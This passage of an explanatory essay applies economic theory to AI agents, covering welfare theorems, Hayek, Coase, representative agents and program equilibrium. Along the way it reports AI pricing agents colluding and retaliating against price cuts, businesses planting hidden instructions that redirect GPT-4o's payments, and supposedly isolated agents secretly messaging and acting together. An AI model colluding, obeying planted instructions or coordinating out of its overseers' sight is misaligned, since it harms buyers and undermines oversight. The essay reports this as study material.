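In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed how this could happen without any agreement. They let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, with no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs usually earned most of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn compared with ordinary competitors. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its own, and both then gradually returned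 to the high price. Retaliation therefore made undercutting unprofitable, just as it makes defecting unprofitable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a similar market. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. The size of the gap depended on the prompt's wording, and a reminder that lower prices usually sell more narrowed it without closing it. Both experiments used small simulated markets, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The rise in German petrol margins after stations adopted pricing algorithms is better evidence that something similar happens in real markets, although it doesn't show how the algorithms raised margins.

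For the two competing firms from the discussion of potential functions, the right remedy depends on whether we measure joint profit or total surplus. At equilibrium, joint profit is 32 out of a possible 36, and total surplus is 64 out of a possible 72. The price of anarchy is 1.125 by either measure, but the firms would have to sell less to raise joint profit and more to raise total surplus.

A coordinator that served only the two firms would cut each firm's output from 4 units to 3. The firms would lose nothing by their own measure, but the buyers' gain would fall from 32 to 18. The best possible total surplus would be 4/3 of the total actually achieved.

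## Where economic analogies hold and where they fail

Economists have long studied decision makers with different goals, so designers of AI agents often borrow their models. A population of agents might behave like a market, one owner's agents like a firm, and a whole economy like a single consumer. But economists built these models for people, and some of the models' assumptions do not hold for software.

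### What a competitive market maximises

The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in 1951, is the best-known argument for letting everyone pursue their own goals. It concerns a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford and demand equals supply for every good. Such an equilibrium is Pareto-efficient under these conditions:

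- Everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is big enough to move them.
- Everything people care about has a price, so nobody helps or harms others except by buying and selling.
- Everyone could always get something slightly better by spending a little more.

To see why, suppose that sharing out the same goods differently would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new bundle must cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their budget, or they could have bought it and spent the change on something better. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than everything people own. This is impossible, because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

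The first cluster game fails the second condition. When A reserves machines and leaves them idle, B loses jobs and A pays nothing. If machine time had a price that balanced supply and demand, A would pay for the idle hours.

Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities if each person's utility function is concave (roughly, extra goods matter less the more someone has). Each person's weight is 1 divided by the utility they would gain from one more dollar. People who own a lot usually gain little from another dollar, so they tend to have large weights.

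Suppose the many users of a large cluster trade day hours and night hours. Half are like Ana, who starts with 8 day hours and 4 night hours, and half are like Ben, who starts with 4 night hours. Someone who ends up with d day hours and n night hours has a utility of ln d + ln n, and therefore spends half their budget on each kind. Supply and demand balance when both kinds cost the same, say $1 an hour. Ana's hours are worth $12, so she ends up with 6 of each kind, and Ben ends up with 2 of each. These amounts maximise

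0.75 × (Ana's utility) + 0.25 × (Ben's utility),

where the weights are Ana's and Ben's shares of their combined wealth.

One function therefore describes where this market settles, but nobody chose its weights. It is a good standard only for someone who thinks the starting shares were fair. The weights can also change without any property changing hands. If everyone starts spending three-quarters of their budget on night hours, a night hour costs three times as much as a day hour. Ben's share of the wealth rises from 25% to 37.5%, and he ends up with 3 hours of each kind, whereas a designer who kept the old weights would still give him 2.

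The second welfare theorem says that, under somewhat stronger conditions, any efficient outcome can become a competitive equilibrium if someone first redistributes what people own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents. It suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing power. In the example, Ana and Ben would each get 4 hours of each kind. The proposal builds on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which is meant to leave nobody preferring anyone else's bundle. Equal budgets and common prices ensure this, because each person could have bought anyone else's bundle instead. But the paper warns that more capable agents might bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences counted.

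Trade between agents can also fail to start. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that each divide their money between buying from the other and producing for themselves. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own production, but gets back what it spends on the other only if the other buys in return. Suppose a dollar spent on its own production gives an agent 1 unit of utility, while a dollar spent on the other gives it 1.5. If each has half a dollar, full trade would give each agent 0.75 a round and no trade gives 0.5. Yet no trade is the only equilibrium, because buying from the other is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the utility a dollar brings. The paper concludes that very powerful agents may contribute nothing to weaker ones. This conclusion depends on a dollar always buying the same utility, whereas a real seller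 without customers could cut its price.

### Knowledge that no planner holds

A coordinator that knew what every user of the cluster owned and wanted could calculate the final allocation without any trading. Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody planning for a whole society could have such data. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship or an underused machine, and only the people on the spot have it. Statistics leave it out because they group together goods that differ in location or quality.

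Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a source of tin runs out, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they never learn why it has become scarce. Hayek didn't think such adjustments were perfect, but he was impressed that thousands of strangers would move in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

The economist Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. By 1967 he thought computers made this trial and error unnecessary. Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* quotes his reply to Hayek and another critic: "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer". A faster computer helps solve the equations, but it does not supply the numbers that go into them,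 which Hayek said the planner would lack.

A better reply to Hayek is that AI agents can communicate easily. An agent could describe its user's circumstances to a coordinator in far more detail than most people would bother to give, and the coordinator could read thousands of these descriptions. But easier communication helps markets as well as planning, because agents could, for example, ask sellers about details that no price conveys.

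Neither a market nor a coordinator helps much if the agents don't know what their users want. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Swap, an experiment in which agents traded books for 201 people. The outcome scored 0.55 by the participants' own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable, and 85% of the shortfall came from the agents' imprecise knowledge of people's preferences. A coordinator relying on the same agents would have had the same problem.

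A coordinator also needs honest reports, but users with conflicting interests may have reason to exaggerate. Tomašev and colleagues add that combining a large number of preferences can easily overwhelm any single coordinator. However, the coordinators Paliskara and colleagues tested usually did better than teams of separate agents. Easy communication probably favours a coordinator when a small group of users is willing to state its needs openly. Hayek's argument remains strong for large populations whose circumstances change quickly and whose members have reasons to conceal what they know.

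### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Microsoft has built a simulated market in which agents represent both customers and businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used it to test language models from 2024 and 2025 in markets with up to 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as live music or outdoor seating.

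An order was worth twice the usual price of its items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If a customer's dishes usually cost $10, a suitable restaurant charging $9 gave that customer 20 − 9 = $11 of benefit. A restaurant that charged the same but lacked the required outdoor seating gave −$9. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own customer's benefit, and the researchers judged the market by the total benefit to customers, which leaves out the businesses' profits.

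When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did worse, but still better than a simple rule that chooses the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores amenities.

Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve the outcome.

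Agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Businesses would therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving their food or cutting their prices. Accepting the first offer hurts a customer only if a later one is better, but the researchers suspect that it contributes to the losses from long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early.

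The welfare theorem assumes that buyers choose the best bundle they can afford, and these agents often didn't. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to the agents' mistakes rather than to bad incentives, so better models might reduce it. Some models were also easy to manipulate. A business could redirect many of GPT-4o's payments to itself by hiding instructions in its own description, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

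In a competitive market, identical goods sell at one price, but when agents bargain, the price can depend on which model a person uses. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment, Project Deal, in which Claude Haiku sold a bicycle for $38 and the more capable Claude Opus sold the same bicycle for $65. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so a person with a weaker agent might not notice the disadvantage.

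Chen and colleagues argue that designers should choose the rules of such markets to maximise a declared objective, such as price accuracy, while keeping everyone above a minimum outcome. This is the idea of setting rewards to serve one objective, applied to a whole market. In their simulation, designing the market's functions together raised the objective by 79% compared with tuning each one separately. But when the market paid an information-gathering agent for every report, the agent repeated old news, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market.

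### Why some work is directed and not traded

Ronald Coase argued in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) that companies exist, even though prices coordinate people well, because using a market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. An employment contract replaces many such deals with one agreement that the employee will follow instructions within certain limits, so employees mostly don't bid for each task. But directing people becomes harder as a firm grows. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

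Suppose it costs $10 to find and negotiate with an outside supplier for each task, and $n to manage the nth task inside the firm. The firm then does 10 tasks itself. If AI agents cut the market cost to $2 and halve the management cost, it does only 4. If the market cost falls to $2 but the management cost falls to a tenth, it does 20. Better agents could therefore make firms either smaller or larger.

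*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives several reasons to expect larger firms. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. A firm can also use what it learns from one agent's work to improve all its other agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth seem intrinsic to people but not to AI.

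The experiments with shared goals give some reason for doubt, because some teams coordinated badly even though their agents had no wages to earn or effort to avoid. One team gained almost nothing from doubling in size.

Economists know that contracts never cover every situation. Human employees fill the gaps with shared norms. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's reward to such an incomplete contract and ask how designers could build agents with a similar grasp of norms. This matters because, in the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, ethical constraints tended to disappear when managers divided up the work.

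Coase's account fits best when one owner controls all the agents. The owner can assign the work directly, or let the agents bid for machine time with tokens if that takes less effort than planning every job. The tokens would then be part of the owner's planning, since the agents wouldn't really own them. When agents have different owners, nobody has the authority to direct them all. Their owners can trade, sign contracts or give a coordinator limited powers over a shared resource. Easier communication reduces the effort that all these arrangements take, but it doesn't give anyone an employer's authority.

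### Why an economy is not one consumer

Economists often simplify a model by replacing millions of people with a "representative agent", a single consumer whose choices stand for everyone's. In 1953 W. M. Gorman worked out when this simplification is exact for any distribution of income. At given prices, everyone must spend an extra dollar the same way, whether they are rich or poor.

People rarely spend extra income in the same way. Suppose Ana spends 80 cents of an extra dollar on computing and Ben spends 20. Moving $100 from Ben to Ana then raises their combined spending on computing by $60, although their total income is the same. A single consumer with that total income would have no reason to buy more.

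In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that we can infer little about an economy from the fact that its members choose consistently. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount of each good people want minus the amount they already own. Total excess demand must vary continuously with prices, stay the same if all prices double, and have a total value of zero. Apart from complications when some prices are close to zero, any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some economy in which everyone chooses perfectly consistently and there are at least as many people as goods.

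An economy can therefore have several equilibria, and demand for a good can rise with its price. Lange's trial-and-error method might also never find the right prices. Herbert Scarf had already published examples in 1960 in which prices rise with excess demand and fall with excess supply, yet cycle forever.

These results are compatible with Negishi's theorem. At any one equilibrium, we can find weights that make a single function fit the outcome. But the weights may change when tastes or ownership change, as they did for Ana and Ben, so the old function may not predict the new equilibrium.

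Alan Kirman's "Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?" (1992) criticised economists for relying on such models anyway. Even if one consumer's choices match the economy's totals, that consumer may respond to a new policy differently from the people it represents. It can also prefer one situation to another when every real person prefers the opposite. A function that describes total behaviour well can therefore be a bad measure of welfare.

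Agents with one owner can be an exception. If they share a goal and all relevant information, we can treat them as one larger agent, as Boutilier did. But agents that serve different people generally can't be treated as one agent, even if they all run the same model. They would meet Gorman's condition if the model spent everyone's extra money in the same way, but it would then ignore differences between its users.

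### Goals that designers and users can set

Economic theory usually takes people's preferences as given. A designer who can choose an agent's goals has more options. This weakens pessimistic results such as Holmström's on shared output and makes the theory of teams with a common goal more relevant.

This freedom is less helpful when rivals set the goals. Hadfield and Koh point out that a user often does better in a negotiation when their agent is less eager to agree. Suppose two agents are dividing $10. If one insists on at least $7 and the other will accept anything, the tougher agent's user gets at least $7. If both insist on at least $7, there is no deal and neither user gets anything. Economists have long known that people can gain by delegating to a tough negotiator, but it is easier to adjust a program's preferences than to find a person with the right temperament. Hadfield and Koh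 warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

Designers may also fail to give an agent the goal they intended. Hadfield and Koh stress that an agent can optimise something without anyone being sure what it is, so a model that assumes agents pursue the goals their designers chose may describe the agents' instructions better than their behaviour.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

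When many people each make small mistakes, the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 shopping agents each buy one unit too many or one too few, with equal probability. If their errors are independent, total demand is typically wrong by about 100 units. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake, total demand is wrong by 10,000 units.

Hadfield and Koh explain that this matters for the welfare theorem because an agent that misunderstands its user buys the wrong things, and that user loses. Unless the market is large and such errors are independent and average zero, they can also move prices, which then no longer reflect what people want. Similar programs can also react to a shock together. Hadfield and Koh note that trading algorithms probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

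The same concern applies to agents that provide information. Chen and colleagues argue that copies of one agent that agree should count as one source. A market that counted a thousand copies as a thousand independent sources would give their agreement far too much weight.

Independence can also fail because agents communicate unexpectedly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and acted together. This weakens predictions that assume competitors decide separately. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a company could sell agents to several rival firms and design them to keep prices high together, so the firms would never need to meet. Similarity can also help agents whose goal is to match one another's choices, as the tests on copies of one model showed.

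### Agents that read each other's code

In the first cluster game, neither agent could credibly promise to share. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in "Program Equilibrium" (2004) that this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. For the cluster, A and B could both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, hoard.*

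Both programs then share, and each user gets 3 jobs. If B's user submits anything else, A's program hoards and B's user gets at most 1. Mutual sharing is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once. Mutual hoarding is still an equilibrium, because if both programs always hoard, neither user can do better by submitting a different one.

A program that requires an exact match is fragile, because it hoards if the other program has even one extra space. Later researchers have studied programs that simulate each other instead. For example, a program could share outright 10% of the time and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs always share, because every chain of simulations ends with one of them sharing outright. Against this program, a player whose program always hoards gets 4 jobs 10% of the time and 1 job otherwise, an average of 1.3. That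 player would get 3 by submitting the same simulating program.

Commitments of this kind weaken the prediction that selfish agents must defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they make bargains between strangers easier to enforce. They could equally help sellers enforce high prices. Each side also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Even then, nobody can reliably predict a language model's choices by inspecting its billions of parameters. Running a copy of the model would be more informative, but rival companies may not allow it.

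### Agents without property of their own

People in a market model have their own budgets, but an AI agent usually spends its principal's money. Negishi's weights therefore depend on what the principals own, not on how many agents they run. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes letting agents hold their own digital wallets, own assets and make binding agreements. The sum that the market maximises would then also include the agents' own goals, with weights that depend on their wealth.

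Property rights also matter for bargaining. Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Suppose B shares in the first cluster game and A is considering hoarding. If A hoards, A would gain one job and B would lose three. If B has a right to its share of the machines, A's gain is too small to compensate B, so A shares. If A has the right to hoard, B can pay A the value of two jobs to share, which leaves both better off. Such bargaining requires each agent to have something to pay with and the authority to spend it. Helou cites similar findings for two agents that learn as they go. Without property rights, they may be unable to reach the highest total, but suitable payments can restore it.

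Economists also rely on fines and damages to make people take account of the harm they cause. A fine has no effect on an agent's choices unless its goals give weight to the money or its principal responds by changing the agent. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign responsibility:

- **Registration.** Every agent that makes a contract has a registered person or company that answers for its actions. This preserves the usual incentives, but courts are often reluctant to hold people liable for conduct they could not foresee or control.
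- **Legal personhood.** People could sue the agent itself, as they can sue a company. The agent would need assets that a court could seize.

Reputation has a similar weakness. It encourages honesty only if the next trading partner can recognise who cheated. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that people and companies have. An owner could relaunch an agent that has a bad record under a new name.

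### Agents that do not choose consistently

The welfare theorems treat each person as having one stable ranking of what they might buy. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives an example of how a language model might lack one. Asked to book flights to a conference, it might choose a return flight after the last session. Given the same request again, it might choose one on the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. More careful instructions could prevent this mistake, but users won't think of every case.

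The evidence is mixed on whether language models choose consistently. Hadfield and Koh cite several studies in which the models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, as well as work that casts doubt on whether they have stable preferences at all. Consistent choices in a test also don't show that an agent will choose what its user wants.

Inconsistency weakens the welfare theorem more than it weakens predictions about demand. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who pick at random from what they can afford will buy less of a good on average when its price rises, because they can afford less of it. A market of erratic agents might therefore still respond to shortages roughly as Hayek described. But the theorem would no longer show that the outcome is efficient for the users, because the agents' purchases would not reliably reflect their users' preferences.
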